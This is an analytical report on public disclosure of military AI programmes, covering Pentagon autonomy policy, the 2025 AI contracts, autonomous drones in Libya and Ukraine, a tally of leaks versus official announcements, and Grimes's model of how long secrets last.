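The United States publishes more about its military AI than China or Russia does. The Pentagon, for example, has published its policy on autonomous weapons since 2012. US courts can also order the release of records that officials want to withhold.

### The Pentagon's rules on autonomy

Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued the first version of the Department of Defense's policy, *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), which was 15 pages long. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is 24 pages long. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the revision added ethical principles, a flowchart for officials and a working group, but no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

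The directive requires two approvals for an autonomous weapon, and three senior officials take part in each. The design must let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to Just Security, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that this phrase was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the circumstances.

Semi-autonomous weapons do not need this approval because they attack only targets that an operator has selected. Supervised autonomous weapons that defend a base, a ship or a drone against incoming missiles and other equipment are also exempt. The directive does not apply to mines or cyber weapons, so it would not cover automatic retaliation of the kind Snowden attributed to MonsterMind.

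A weapon's category also depends on how the military intends to use it. The Altius drones made by Anduril, an American defence company, can recognise and track targets by themselves, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to attack. The drones appear to need no senior review when used this way. Letting them attack without an operator's decision would require a senior review, but the Pentagon would not have to announce it.

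The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon has another gap, because it lets an operator select a "specific target group" instead of a single target. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks, but the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. The directive does not make clear whether the drones may then hunt for the tanks one by one, or whether that would make the swarm an autonomous weapon.

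The 2023 version also loosened some of the wording. Toh and Ayoub point out that the first directive required testing to "ensure" that weapons were robust enough to minimise failures, while the second requires only "sufficient confidence". The definition of an unintended engagement changed too. The Pentagon called this a clarification, but human rights experts argue that it could let the military overlook civilians harmed in an attack on an intended target.

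The directive does not identify the weapons that officials have reviewed. In 2019 the Congressional Research Service reported that none was known to have been reviewed. The Pentagon may have had no such weapons, or all of them may have qualified for an exemption. The question came up again at a briefing for civil society groups in January 2023, where a Pentagon official declined to comment "on individual weapons systems", according to Human Rights Watch (2023). The official could have said whether there had been any reviews without naming a weapon.

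### Reports to Congress

Congress has since passed three laws to obtain this information. The first, from the 2024 defence budget cycle, requires the defence secretary to notify the defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and explain it, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The second and most ambitious law, U.S. Congress' *Reports on approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapon systems*, requires an annual report listing the weapons that senior officials have approved, those for which they have waived the review, those under review and those they have refused. The first report was due by 31 December 2025. The third law, U.S. Congress' *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, gives the secretary 30 days to report each waiver, the reason for it and its expected duration.

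The reports must be unclassified, but the secretary may put sensitive material in a classified annex. Neither reporting law requires publication. Almost three months after the first deadline, the Congressional Research Service wrote that officials had still not publicly confirmed whether the United States had developed lethal autonomous weapons. If the Pentagon submitted the report on time, its main contents had not reached the public.

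Even a complete report would omit weapons that are exempt from review. The senior officials have not approved, refused or granted a waiver for these weapons, so they would appear on none of the four lists. The directive calls for officials to document each exemption before development and again before fielding, but Congress did not ask for those documents.

### Replicator and the war with Iran

The Pentagon has been more willing to publicise its plans for drones. Replicator, a programme that began under President Biden, is meant to produce thousands of cheap, disposable drones and other weapons. Toh and Ayoub write that it has moved from the Defense Innovation Unit, which works with technology companies, to a new group under Special Operations Command. In January 2026 the two organisations launched a $100 million contest for software that turns a commander's orders into instructions for a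 swarm. One successful team, led by the software company Applied Intuition, plans to use an OpenAI model to translate voice commands.

Public contract records show that Applied Intuition also won a Replicator contract in September 2024. The contract is worth up to $171 million, of which the government had committed $20 million, and its stated purpose is to develop "autonomy software for drones". That could mean software that keeps a drone on course when its radio fails or software that chooses what to attack. The Pentagon's budget uses the term broadly too, since the $13.4 billion it requested for "autonomy and autonomous systems" in 2026 includes drones that people fly by remote control.

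The Autonomous Warfare Command is also meant to fix an equipment purchasing system that has not kept up with technology, according to *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026).

Admiral Cooper's statement on AI in the Iran war came closer to describing combat, but he did not name the tools, link them to any strike or say how often officers reject what the software proposes. Khlaaf pointed out in the Democracy Now! interview that without such details, outsiders cannot check whether AI recommended a given target.

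Cooper also promised that humans would always make the final decisions. In September, however, witnesses told Congress that human approval might not be enough to keep people in control, because AI shortens the time they have to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

### The AI contracts of 2025

In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Fourteen months later The Intercept published more than 400 pages of the paperwork, obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit with the help of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The table compares the announcement by the Pentagon's AI office (CDAO, 2025) with the documents as described in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026).

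| Subject | Announcement, July 2025 | Documents, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum value | $200 million for each company | The same |
| Purpose | AI agents for "a variety of mission areas" | Prototypes for uses from warfighting and intelligence to logistics |
| Sharing information | Not mentioned | A two-way exchange between the Pentagon and each company |
| Company staff | Not mentioned | OpenAI engineers may work in combatant commands (added February 2026) |
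| Oversight of the system | Not mentioned | A section in OpenAI's amended contract, entirely redacted |

The Pentagon had already announced the contracts and their maximum value, but the lawsuit revealed how closely the companies and the military would work together. Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge, told The Intercept that this appeared to be the first explicit account of that collaboration. She said engineers were working in lockstep with the military on systems for "surveillance, targeting, and killing". The contracts are broad enough to allow such work, but the published passages do not describe a system that chose a target.

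The redacted oversight section might have shown what OpenAI can learn about the military's use of its models. Suppliers may know little about how the military uses their products. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that Central Command had used Anthropic's model in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets. When Bloomberg asked Dario Amodei whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in the strike on the school in Minab, he said he did not know. The documents released for Google and xAI contain no oversight section, but The Intercept was still waiting for the two companies' agreements covering classified networks.

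One clause in the document the government released called for OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates", meaning they would seldom turn down a request. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that when its reporter tried to confirm the wording, a government lawyer first said the document was the signed contract. Hours later, after the reporter had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew that confirmation, and days afterwards said the document was not the final version.

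OpenAI said it had rejected the wording in an early draft and had never agreed to it. Some evidence suggests that it did agree. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, nothing it received was marked as a draft, and on a separate page signed on 6 February 2026, both sides accepted a version with the same number, "P00003". But they could have signed a corrected text under that number. The Pentagon promised to supply the correct document but gave no date.

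The clause is therefore good evidence of what the Pentagon wanted, but not of what OpenAI accepted. Its meaning is also uncertain. Khlaaf thought it probably referred to a model with few or no safeguards, but a milder reading is possible, because the public version of ChatGPT refuses some questions that are routine for a soldier. OpenAI's later contract for classified networks has a section with the same heading, but the government blacked out all the text.

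Other records requests have produced less. The Air Force Research Laboratory paid more than $100,000 to a company that provides generative AI to the Pentagon, and answered a records request with page after page of blacked-out text, according to 404 Media's *Air Force Documents on Gen AI Test*. Information about testing is particularly lacking. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who oversaw Maven, told DefenseScoop that an official's answers about the four contracts should have explained how the Pentagon would work with the companies on testing. He also wanted to know whether the companies had handed over their model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves.

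### The civilian casualty files

Court-ordered releases have revealed much more about the results of air strikes. In December 2021 The New York Times published an investigation by Azmat Khan based on more than 1,300 confidential military assessments of alleged civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria. The newspaper began requesting them in 2017 and sued the Pentagon and Central Command to get them.

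The files describe individual mistakes, which the government's 2016 casualty totals did not. In November 2015, for example, American forces bombed a building in Ramadi after watching a man drag an "unknown heavy object" into what they took to be an ISIS fighting position. A military review concluded that the object was a child, who died in the strike. None of the records the Times received contained a finding of wrongdoing or any disciplinary action.

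These assessments are the military's own admissions, so they are strong evidence of the errors they describe. They are much weaker evidence of the total number of deaths, because reviewers relied heavily on the military's video and strike logs. Khan visited many strike sites and found deaths that the assessments had missed or dismissed.

Documents like these also contain remarks that a press office would remove. Toh and Ayoub cite unsealed Pentagon records in which drone operators called an imminent strike "play time" and people running from the aftermath "squirters".

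The assessments cover September 2014 to January 2018, and Maven reached its first war zones only in December 2017. They can therefore show the mistakes people made before the software arrived, but not how the software performed. A comparison would need similar files from the Iran war. *The Intercept Sues U.S. Military Over Iran Casualty Tally* (Valdez, 2026) reports that The Intercept and the Freedom of the Press Foundation filed two lawsuits in November 2026 to enforce requests for military records, one of which concerned casualties in that war.

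### Public records in Britain

Without a leak or a lawsuit, the small British campaign group Drone Wars UK has listed 26 Ministry of Defence programmes that develop AI for warfare. The list accompanies the group's paper *Killing By Code*, describes each programme briefly and gives its current status. The group believes it is the first such list. The programmes include Project Spotter, which supports military intelligence, and Project Castle, which uses AI in cyber warfare.

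The ministry refused to give details of Deep Thought, Omnia and Organon, three air force programmes on the list. The public knows little about them except that they exist and involve AI. Drone Wars UK also assumes there are other, classified programmes.

The best-documented programme is Asgard, a network that uses AI to speed up the British Army's strikes. The Ministry of Defence announced it in October 2024, tested it in Estonia in May 2025 and showed it to selected journalists that July. A tender notice the same month covered software for the "Decide" stage of targeting, which comes between detecting a target and attacking it. In January 2026 the ministry named 26 companies that had won places on the four-year scheme.

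The cost is unclear. Some notices indicate that the contracts are worth £180 million to £216 million in total, while others suggest that this is the amount for each of five categories of work, which would bring the total to about £1 billion.

The notices also contain little about human control. The government has said it has "no intention" of developing a fully autonomous weapon. But The i Paper reported after the July briefing that Asgard could technically run without human oversight, and that insiders did not rule out allowing this if ethical and legal considerations changed.

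### Wreckage from Libya and Ukraine

A weapon used in combat is harder to hide because the enemy may recover it. In March 2021 a United Nations panel monitoring the arms embargo on Libya reported that, in fighting there a year earlier, drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down retreating forces and supply convoys. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish attack drone. The panel said these weapons were "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

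The panel did not state that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone or had operated autonomously during a particular attack, although news outlets took its account as the first report of a robot killing people on its own. The panel also described the retreating forces as "remotely engaged", which could mean that people were steering the drones.

The phrase about data connectivity is ambiguous too. A drone that loses its radio link may continue towards a target its operator has already chosen, which would make it semi-autonomous. Just Security reports that the manufacturer, STM, disputes that the drone was fully autonomous and says an operator carries out its precision strikes. STM has an interest in saying so, but the panel published no flight records contradicting it. Wreckage could establish that the Kargu-2 was in Libya, and therefore that someone had broken the embargo, which was the question the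 panel had to answer.

Drones recovered in Ukraine provide more technical detail. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence reported that the Russian V2U carries a camera and a Chinese-made minicomputer with an Nvidia Jetson Orin module, a small processor powerful enough to recognise objects in video. A drone that only flew to fixed coordinates would have little need for such a computer, so the finding supports the claim that the V2U can navigate and look for targets without a radio link.

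The recovered module does not prove that Russian forces let the drone choose its targets. The same kind of module is common in commercial robots, and the processor alone doesn't show what its software is allowed to do. Investigators would need to recover the software and the settings for a particular flight, and even then they might not know what the crew had selected before launch.

### Are autonomous weapons known mainly through these channels?

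The public record on autonomous weapons looks very different from the record on surveillance and targeting software. The table lists four weapons that analysts often describe as autonomous or nearly autonomous, with the main evidence for each.

| Weapon | Main public evidence | Still uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Harpy (Israel), 1990s | Manufacturer's publicity | How often it has attacked the wrong radar |
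| Kargu-2 (Turkey), Libya, 2020 | UN panel and manufacturer's publicity | Whether it chose any target itself |
| Altius (United States) | Manufacturer's publicity and an interview | Whether forces would let it attack without approval |
| V2U (Russia), 2025 | Captured drones | How often it chooses its own targets |

None of the four became known through a leaked document. Leaks have mainly provided plans and warnings, such as the idea of coordinated swarm attacks at Alabuga and Snowden's account of MonsterMind. Official and physical evidence is therefore the main source on the autonomous weapons the public knows about.

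The difference arises partly because companies advertise weapons to foreign customers, and armies may want rivals to know what their weapons can do. A loitering munition that misses its target also leaves debris that people can recover and examine. But targeting software like Lavender stays on a server, and the damage from a bombing doesn't show whether the software was used to choose the target.

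The same reasons make the sample misleading. If a government bought an autonomous weapon in secret and never fired it, there would be no brochure or wreckage to find, so the absence of leaks cannot show that no such weapons exist. Just Security found no reports that the United States had deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, but it also found no direct official denial. It also mentioned Project Whiplash, a reported effort to build autonomous armed jet skis.

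These sources also don't usually show whether an operator approved a particular attack. Only the crew's account or the flight log could show that, so the evidence would probably have to come from an insider, a leak or a court order.

### Shrinking oversight in the United States

Some official sources are being cut back. Toh and Ayoub report that Hegseth halved the staff of the Pentagon's operational testing office and ended its contractor support. The office oversees tests of 268 weapons systems, and its unclassified annual report is one of the few official sources on how well weapons perform. Tests can expose serious flaws. In 2021 the Air Force found that a target recognition system detected missile threats correctly only 25 per cent of the time when the footage came from an unfamiliar angle.

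The government has also deleted public records of roughly $200 million of AI surveillance contracts, including one for $142 million with ECS Federal, the company through which Google had worked on Maven. The journalist Jack Poulson noticed the deletions and reported in *Pentagon confirms erasure of Project Maven-related contract records* that a defence official justified them by citing national-security exceptions in the purchasing rules.

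The way the Pentagon buys AI also keeps information from the public. It often awards prototype contracts to groups of companies, and public records do not always name every member or show how they divide the money. Freedom-of-information law exempts trade secrets from disclosure. In 2022 the Defense Innovation Unit found that contractors often omitted basic details of how their algorithms worked from its questionnaires on responsible AI. It concluded that the Pentagon depended on suppliers to monitor themselves. In 2025 the unit removed the guidelines behind the questionnaires from its website.

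The Brennan Center campaigns for tighter rules, and Toh and Ayoub chose their examples accordingly. Congress has demanded reports on autonomous weapons and waivers, but those reports are of limited use if the Pentagon has fewer people to run the tests. In June 2026 Senator Adam Schiff introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, which would write design and safety requirements for these weapons into law.

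The secrecy extends to the government's checks on commercial AI. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give officials access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it. The framework covers models for the general market, not weapons, but companies that make those models also supply the Pentagon.

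## How often leaks came first

Nobody appears to have published a count of how often leaks, rather than official announcements, first revealed a military AI or surveillance programme. The published tallies measure other things. Taylor (2025), in *Bilateral consequences of compromised intelligence operations, 1985-2020*, examined 174 exposed operations for the diplomatic damage each exposure caused, not for how it came about. A US Senate committee counted 125 news articles containing high-profile leaks in the first four months of President Trump's first term, about one a day, according to The Washington Times (2017). Some of those leaks concerned private statements and investigations, not programmes.

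The Justice Department counts the leaks that agencies report to it, but the Federation of American Scientists pointed out that this count has no relation to how much secret material came out. Neither Edward Snowden's archive nor the files that Chelsea Manning, an Army analyst, released in 2010 clearly stand out in it. Counting programmes instead of leaks avoids that problem, though it gives a large archive more weight.

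### Coding rules

The count covers 17 cases. For each, the table gives the channel that first made three facts public: that the programme existed, that someone was using it, and how well it worked. The following rules apply:

- Existence is public once outsiders can identify the programme, either by name or from a description that later evidence ties to it.
- Use means that an armed force, intelligence agency or police force was operating the system. A plan, contract or trial is not enough.
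- Performance means a test result, an error rate or a specific account of success or failure. The number of targets a system produces does not count, because it doesn't show whether they were the right targets.
- "Document" means leaked files or data, including a copied app. "Insider" means a person with direct knowledge whose account came out without files. If an article used both, the entry is "document" where the files support the fact in question.
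- "Official" includes announcements by a supplier. "Compelled" covers lawsuits, records requests and legislative inquiries, and "physical" covers wreckage and other evidence from the battlefield.
- The earliest report counts even if nobody had confirmed it at the time. A question mark shows that the channel, the date or the fact itself is in doubt.

The last column gives the disclosure lag, the time from first known use to the first public evidence of that use.

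| Case | Existence | Use | Performance | Disclosure lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam barrier | Official, October 1969 (?) | Official, July 1970 (?) | Compelled, 1971 | Over 2½ years |
| ECHELON | Insider, August 1988 | Insider, August 1988 | None | At least 15 years (?) |
| NSA phone records | Insider, 2006 (?) | Insider, 2006 (?) | Official, January 2014 | Unclear; 7 years to the first document |
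| PRISM | Document, June 2013 | Document, June 2013 | None | About 6 years |
| TURBINE | Document, 2013 | Document, March 2014 | None | At least 3½ years |
| SKYNET | Document, 2015 | Document, 2015 (?) | Document, 2015 | About 3½ years |
| Haymaker | Document, October 2015 | Document, October 2015 | Document, October 2015 | Almost 4 years |
| Xinjiang platform | Official, March 2016 (?) | Document, 2019 (?) | None | About 2 years |
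| Maven | Official, April 2017 | Official, December 2017 | Official, December 2017 | Weeks at most |
| Kargu-2 | Official (manufacturer), undated | Physical, March 2021 | None | About 1 year |
| Gospel | Official, May 2021 | Official, May 2021 | None | Weeks (?) |
| Vulkan tools | Document, March 2023 | None | None | Unknown |
| Replicator | Official, 2023 | None | None | Unknown |
| Lavender | Insider, April 2024 (?) | Insider, April 2024 (?) | Insider, April 2024 | 6 months (?) |
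| 2025 AI contracts | Official, July 2025 | Official, 2026 (?) | None | Unknown |
| Microsoft's storage for Unit 8200 | Document, August 2025 | Document, August 2025 | None | About 3 years |
| Claude in the Caracas raid | Official, July 2025 (?) | Insider, February 2026 (?) | Insider, 2026 (?) | 6 weeks |

### The doubtful entries

The press had named Gospel two and a half years before +972 Magazine's inside sources made it famous in November 2023. Slashdot, a technology news site, quotes a Jerusalem Post article about the fighting of May 2021 that said Israeli forces had used Gospel and two other programs, Alchemist and Depth of Wisdom. The insiders later described how officers worked with Gospel but gave no error rate. RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI* expresses doubt that the software was as sophisticated or autonomous as press reports suggested.

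Lavender is harder to classify. If it was the system that Colonel Yoav described in his lecture of February 2023, an official revealed it 14 months before the insiders did. Ynetnews covered the lecture, as did Israel Defense in *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander*. But Human Rights Watch could not rule out that he was describing a separate system, so this section counts Lavender as first revealed by the insiders.

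USA Today could not fully confirm its 2006 report on the NSA's phone records programme. Readers who disregard that report would date the disclosure to the leaked court order of June 2013. The programme would then move from the insider column to the document column, but it would still count as a leak in the broader sense.

Trade magazines may have described the Vietnam barrier's sensors before General Westmoreland did. Senator Goldwater was speaking as a senator when he disclosed their use in Laos, but he did not intend to reveal a secret. The barrier's entry could reasonably be "insider".

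CETC's March 2016 announcement described software to predict terrorism, which may have been only part of the Xinjiang platform. Published purchasing notices may have shown that the platform was in use before the 2019 leaks. The SKYNET slides show that analysts received the programme's reports, but not whether anyone acted on them.

Biddle wrote that the commercial AI prototypes from the 2025 contracts became the basis of tools now running on classified networks. The Pentagon and the companies had announced agreements to put the tools there, but the agreements do not show when anyone began to use them.

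For the Caracas raid, "existence" means that the military had access to Claude. The reports of its use came from unnamed people, some of whom may have had permission to talk. According to The Intercept (2014), most disclosures of secrets in Washington are "pleaks", a term coined by law professor David Pozen for something between an official plant and a leak. When the reports appeared, the Pentagon was in a dispute with Anthropic, and senior officials were giving their side to journalists. If superiors approved the disclosure, it belongs under "official".

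### Two counts

Leaked documents were the first public evidence that a programme existed in six of the 17 cases, or 35 per cent. If insider testimony also counts as a leak, the number rises to nine, or 53 per cent.

The next table repeats the count for use and performance, and adds the involvement of an outside company or partner, which the main table omits. Documents first revealed the partner in five cases: the JASON scientists who designed the Vietnam barrier, the PRISM companies, SKYNET's university partners, Microsoft and Vulkan. Insiders first revealed it for ECHELON, the phone records and Maven. Official announcements or public purchasing records came first for Claude, the 2025 contracts, the Xinjiang platform, Kargu-2 and Replicator. The other four cases have no known outside partner.

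The percentages exclude cases with no evidence on the fact in question. The last column shows how much the broad count changes if the doubtful entries do.

| Fact | Cases with evidence | Documents first | Documents or insiders first | Range for the broad count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | 17 | 6 (35%) | 9 (53%) | 47–59% |
| Outside company or partner | 13 | 5 (38%) | 8 (62%) | 58–62% |
| Use | 15 | 6 (40%) | 10 (67%) | 43–79% |
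| Performance | 7 | 2 (29%) | 4 (57%) | 43–57% |

Leaks in the broad sense came first more often for use, partners and performance than for existence, but the differences are small. Use has only one more leak-led case than existence, and most of the percentage gap comes from excluding two cases with no evidence of use. For performance, a single case changes the share by 14 percentage points. If only leaked documents are counted, performance has the lowest share of the four.

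Tracing each programme from one fact to the next gives somewhat better support for the idea that governments announce programmes and leaks fill in the rest. Officials or suppliers disclosed the existence of eight programmes. For four of these, a leak or an insider then first revealed another fact: JASON's part in the barrier, Google's part in Maven, the Xinjiang platform's use and Claude's use in Caracas. The reverse happened once, when insiders exposed the phone-records programme and an official watchdog later gave the first assessment of whether it worked. In most of the other cases where a leak came first, the same files or witnesses revealed both the programme and its use, so these entries are not independent.

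Counting only the first disclosure also gives too much credit to early official figures. Maven's performance entry uses General Shanahan's figure of 80 per cent and leaves out the much worse results that insiders described eight years later. The official entry for Maven's use is just as incomplete because, according to Shabibi, the number of strikes it aided is still classified.

For ten of the 17 programmes there is no performance evidence from any channel.

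Among the table's 39 entries with evidence, only the Vietnam barrier was first disclosed by a court or legislature, in Senate hearings. People can rarely demand records about a programme they have never heard of. Even when they know what to ask for, they may get nothing. The Intercept reported that the Pentagon withheld all 5,000 pages on Google's Maven work.

### Why this is not a leak rate

The 53 per cent figure describes 17 well-known cases. It is not the chance that a secret programme will leak, because a programme that stayed secret could never enter the table. If five programmes leaked, newspapers would publish the same stories whether the government had hidden ten programmes or 100, but the leak rate would be 50 per cent in the first case and 5 per cent in the second.

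*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) acknowledges the same gap in the history of nuclear weapons, but suggests that few nuclear secrets remain, because a state that wants its bomb to deter enemies or win prestige has to let others know about it, and a new government may reveal what an old one hid. The deterrence argument may hold for a drone swarm, but it is much weaker for surveillance software, which works best when its targets don't know about it.

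The table also favours well-known cases. SKYNET and Lavender are there because leaks made them notorious. Alchemist and Depth of Wisdom, which the Jerusalem Post named alongside Gospel, are missing because hardly anyone wrote about them again. Fire Factory is missing for the same reason. Lieber Institute's *Beyond the Headlines* (2024) describes it as an Israeli system that calculates how much ammunition a set of strikes needs and proposes a timetable.

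Even the disclosure of a very sensitive programme may attract little lasting attention. In March 2014 John Inglis, who had retired as the NSA's deputy director that January, disclosed that the agency had intercepted every email, text message and phone-location signal in Iraq in real time, according to The Intercept (2014). Because he had already retired, the coding rules would make this an insider case. Adding it to the table with the officially disclosed Israeli programmes Alchemist and Depth of Wisdom would lower the broad share to ten of 20, or half. Adding only the two Israeli programmes would make the share nine of 19, or 47 per cent.

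Snowden's archive has the opposite effect, because it revealed PRISM, SKYNET and TURBINE, three of the six programmes first exposed by leaked documents. Without those three, documents came first in three of the remaining 14 cases (21 per cent), and documents or insiders came first in six (43 per cent). Taylor also had to decide whether to count the Snowden disclosures as one case or many, and listed them as 11. Counting them once would understate what the archive revealed, but listing them separately makes one man's decision look like a general tendency.

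Ten of the 17 cases are American, and the American group here also includes ECHELON, a joint system in which the United States was a leading member. Three are Israeli, and China, Russia and Turkey have one each. The broad share is similar inside and outside the American group, at six of 11 and three of six, but six cases are too few to show that nationality makes no difference. A different way of finding cases would produce a different mix. Taylor's file of exposed spying operations lists 53 by China and 18 by the United States, and more than half of the Chinese ones targeted the United States. Taylor warns that governments often deal with an exposed operation in private, and that authoritarian states are especially reluctant to admit being spied on.

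### Adding routine programmes

Most military AI projects never become a scandal, so a fairer denominator would include those that appear in press releases, budgets and tender notices. Drone Wars UK found 26 British programmes without a leak or a lawsuit. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Pentagon signed agreements in May 2026 with seven AI companies to put their models on classified networks. Toh and Ayoub's study for the Brennan Center cites more than 800 Pentagon AI projects in unclassified spending as of 2023. The table adds these groups one at a time, on the assumption that no leak or insider revealed any of them first.

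| Cases included | Total | Documents first | Documents or insiders first |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 17 cases | 17 | 35% | 53% |
| Plus 26 British programmes | 43 | 14% | 21% |
| Plus seven Pentagon agreements | 50 | 12% | 18% |
| Plus 800 Pentagon projects | 850 | 0.7% | 1.1% |

The assumption may be wrong for some of the additions. Britain's Ministry of Defence refuses to describe three of the 26 programmes. If a leak had revealed all three, the broad share in the second row would be 28 per cent instead of 21. The last row is the least reliable, because the public may not be able to learn what a project does from a line in a budget. Some of the 800 may also overlap with cases already counted.

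The shares also depend on how cases are counted. In the main table, the four contracts of July 2025 count as one case, but the seven agreements of May 2026 count as seven. Counting those seven as one would raise the broad share in the third row from 18 to 20 per cent.

Leaks were the first source for a very small share of all known military AI projects, but for about half of the surveillance and targeting cases that drew the most public attention. None of these totals is the correct one. Counting every project gives software for scheduling repairs the same weight as a system that helps choose whom to kill, although governments have far less reason to hide the repair software.

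## How long large secrets last

A count of exposed programmes cannot show how likely a secret is to come out. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) tried to calculate that likelihood from the number of people who know the secret. He was testing popular conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the Moon landings, but his formula could also apply to a weapons programme.

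### Grimes's formula

Suppose that N people know a secret and that each has the same small probability, p, of giving it away in any one year, by accident or on purpose. One person keeps quiet for the year with probability 1 − p. If they all act independently, the whole group keeps quiet with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one leak that year is therefore

φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Grimes treated φ as a steady rate of leaks and assumed that a single leak exposes the secret. Under the standard mathematics for rare, independent events (a Poisson process), the chance of no leak in t years is exp(−tφ). The chance that the secret is out by year t is then

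L = 1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

The original paper also applied this formula to groups that shrink as their members die, and there it went wrong. In one example, the chance that a secret had come out rose to 38 per cent after 29 years and then fell, which is impossible because nobody can make an exposed secret secret again. Three days after publication, a reader using the name nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, compared the result to dead patients springing back to life. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced tφ with the total of φ over all the years so far:

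L = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵗ φ(s) ds)

If the group stays the same size, that total is tφ. The formula for a constant group therefore still holds, and so do the paper's main results, which relied on it.

### Estimating how often people leak

Grimes used three scandals to estimate p, the chance that any one person keeping a secret will expose it in a given year. One was PRISM, the NSA's collection of data from internet companies, which Snowden exposed. Another was the Tuskegee experiment, in which US government doctors withheld penicillin from black men with syphilis. The third was the FBI laboratory's use of unsound forensic methods, which the FBI chemist Frederic Whitehurst revealed.

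Grimes assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. Setting L to exactly 0.5 makes tφ equal to 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, and rearranging gives a minimum value for p:

p = 1 − (1 − 0.693/t)^(1/N)

For PRISM, he took N as 30,000 and t as six years. Since 0.693/6 is 0.1155, p is 1 − 0.8845^(1/30,000), or about 4 in a million per year. At that rate, one person would leak about once in 240,000 years. Tuskegee, with 6,700 people and 25 years, gives almost the same p. The FBI case, with 500 people and six years, gives about 245 in a million per year.

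These rates give very different predictions. If 300 people know a secret, the lower rate makes φ about 0.0012 a year. Over five years, tφ is 0.0061 and the chance of exposure is 0.6 per cent. At the higher rate, φ is 0.071, tφ is 0.354 and the chance is 30 per cent. The table shows the same calculation for larger groups.

| People who know | Chance of exposure within five years, at 4 in a million | At 245 in a million |
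|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.6% | 30% |
| 3,000 | 6% | 93% |
| 30,000 | 44% | 99% |

To keep the five-year risk below 5 per cent, a government could tell about 2,500 people at the lower rate, but only 42 at the higher one.

The formula also understates the risk for very large groups. Because φ is a probability and cannot exceed 1, the chance of exposure in the first year cannot pass 63 per cent, even if a million people know. Counting in weeks instead of years largely removes this ceiling. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, used weeks and found that a plot among 887,000 drug-company staff would reach a 95 per cent chance of exposure in 45 weeks. His 2016 paper had estimated more than three years for a similar plot among 714,000 people. Most of the difference comes from the change of unit, since counting in weeks would cut the 2016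 estimate to about 56 weeks. For a few thousand people the distortion is slight, and removing it would raise the 93 per cent in the table to about 97.

### Why the estimates are weak

The PRISM and FBI rates differ only because the headcounts do. Both secrets lasted six years, but the PRISM headcount of 30,000 is 60 times the FBI's 500. Neither figure is the number of people who knew. Grimes counted the NSA's whole staff for PRISM and the FBI's whole forensic staff for the laboratory scandal, although only 28 agents did the hair analysis that was its best-known part. He overcounted deliberately, because a larger headcount gives a lower leak rate per person, which makes secrets look easier to keep.

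This way of counting does little harm if the next organisation is counted the same way, but applying the rate of 4 in a million to a list of people cleared for one project would be seriously misleading. If only 1,000 NSA employees had known about PRISM, the same six years would imply a rate of 123 in a million, and the five-year risk of exposure for a secret known to 300 people would be about 17 per cent instead of 0.6 per cent.

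Ross points out in *Can You Keep a Secret?* that Grimes never considers a small group of plotters inside a large organisation. Grimes's Moon-landing calculation treats all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak as conspirators. Hagen (2022) suggests in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* that perhaps a few hundred people could have revealed such a hoax.

Hagen also objects that Grimes used only secrets that came out. If the NSA had run ten programmes the size of PRISM for six years and only one had leaked, that would be one leak in 1.8 million person-years, or about 0.6 in a million, roughly a seventh of Grimes's figure. Grimes accepts that his choice of cases may have inflated p, but expects his generous headcounts to outweigh this. He may be right, but nobody knows the size of either error. In the discussion that nmrqip started, another reader argued that three cases were far too few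 to give a general value for p, and the paper's editor replied that three estimates were better than none.

A starting date is just as hard to choose. Grimes counted the FBI case from 1992, when Whitehurst began writing to his superiors. Counting from 1932, when the laboratory opened, would cut the rate from 245 to 21 in a million. He reasonably rejected that date because the staff of 1932 could hardly have known that their methods were unsound.

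The Tuskegee case hardly fits the model, because the researchers published their work in medical journals. Outrage ended the experiment in 1972, after Peter Buxtun, a health official, took the story to the press. A leak may also go unnoticed. Margaret Newsham's account of ECHELON appeared about ten years before the system attracted wide attention. Grimes's p is therefore closer to the rate of leaks that people notice and believe than to the rate at which insiders talk.

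People also do not decide independently whether to talk. An unlawful order or a lost war may give a whole unit a reason to speak out, while shared loyalty may keep everyone quiet. One person can expose many programmes at once, as Snowden did.

Differences between programmes also make old secrets safer than Grimes's formula implies, because the formula gives a secret of constant size the same risk of exposure every year. Suppose half of all programmes with 3,000 people leak at the lower rate and half at the higher. About 49 per cent would come out within five years, nearly all from the leakier half. Of those still secret, only about 12 per cent would come out in the next five years.

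### Bletchley Park

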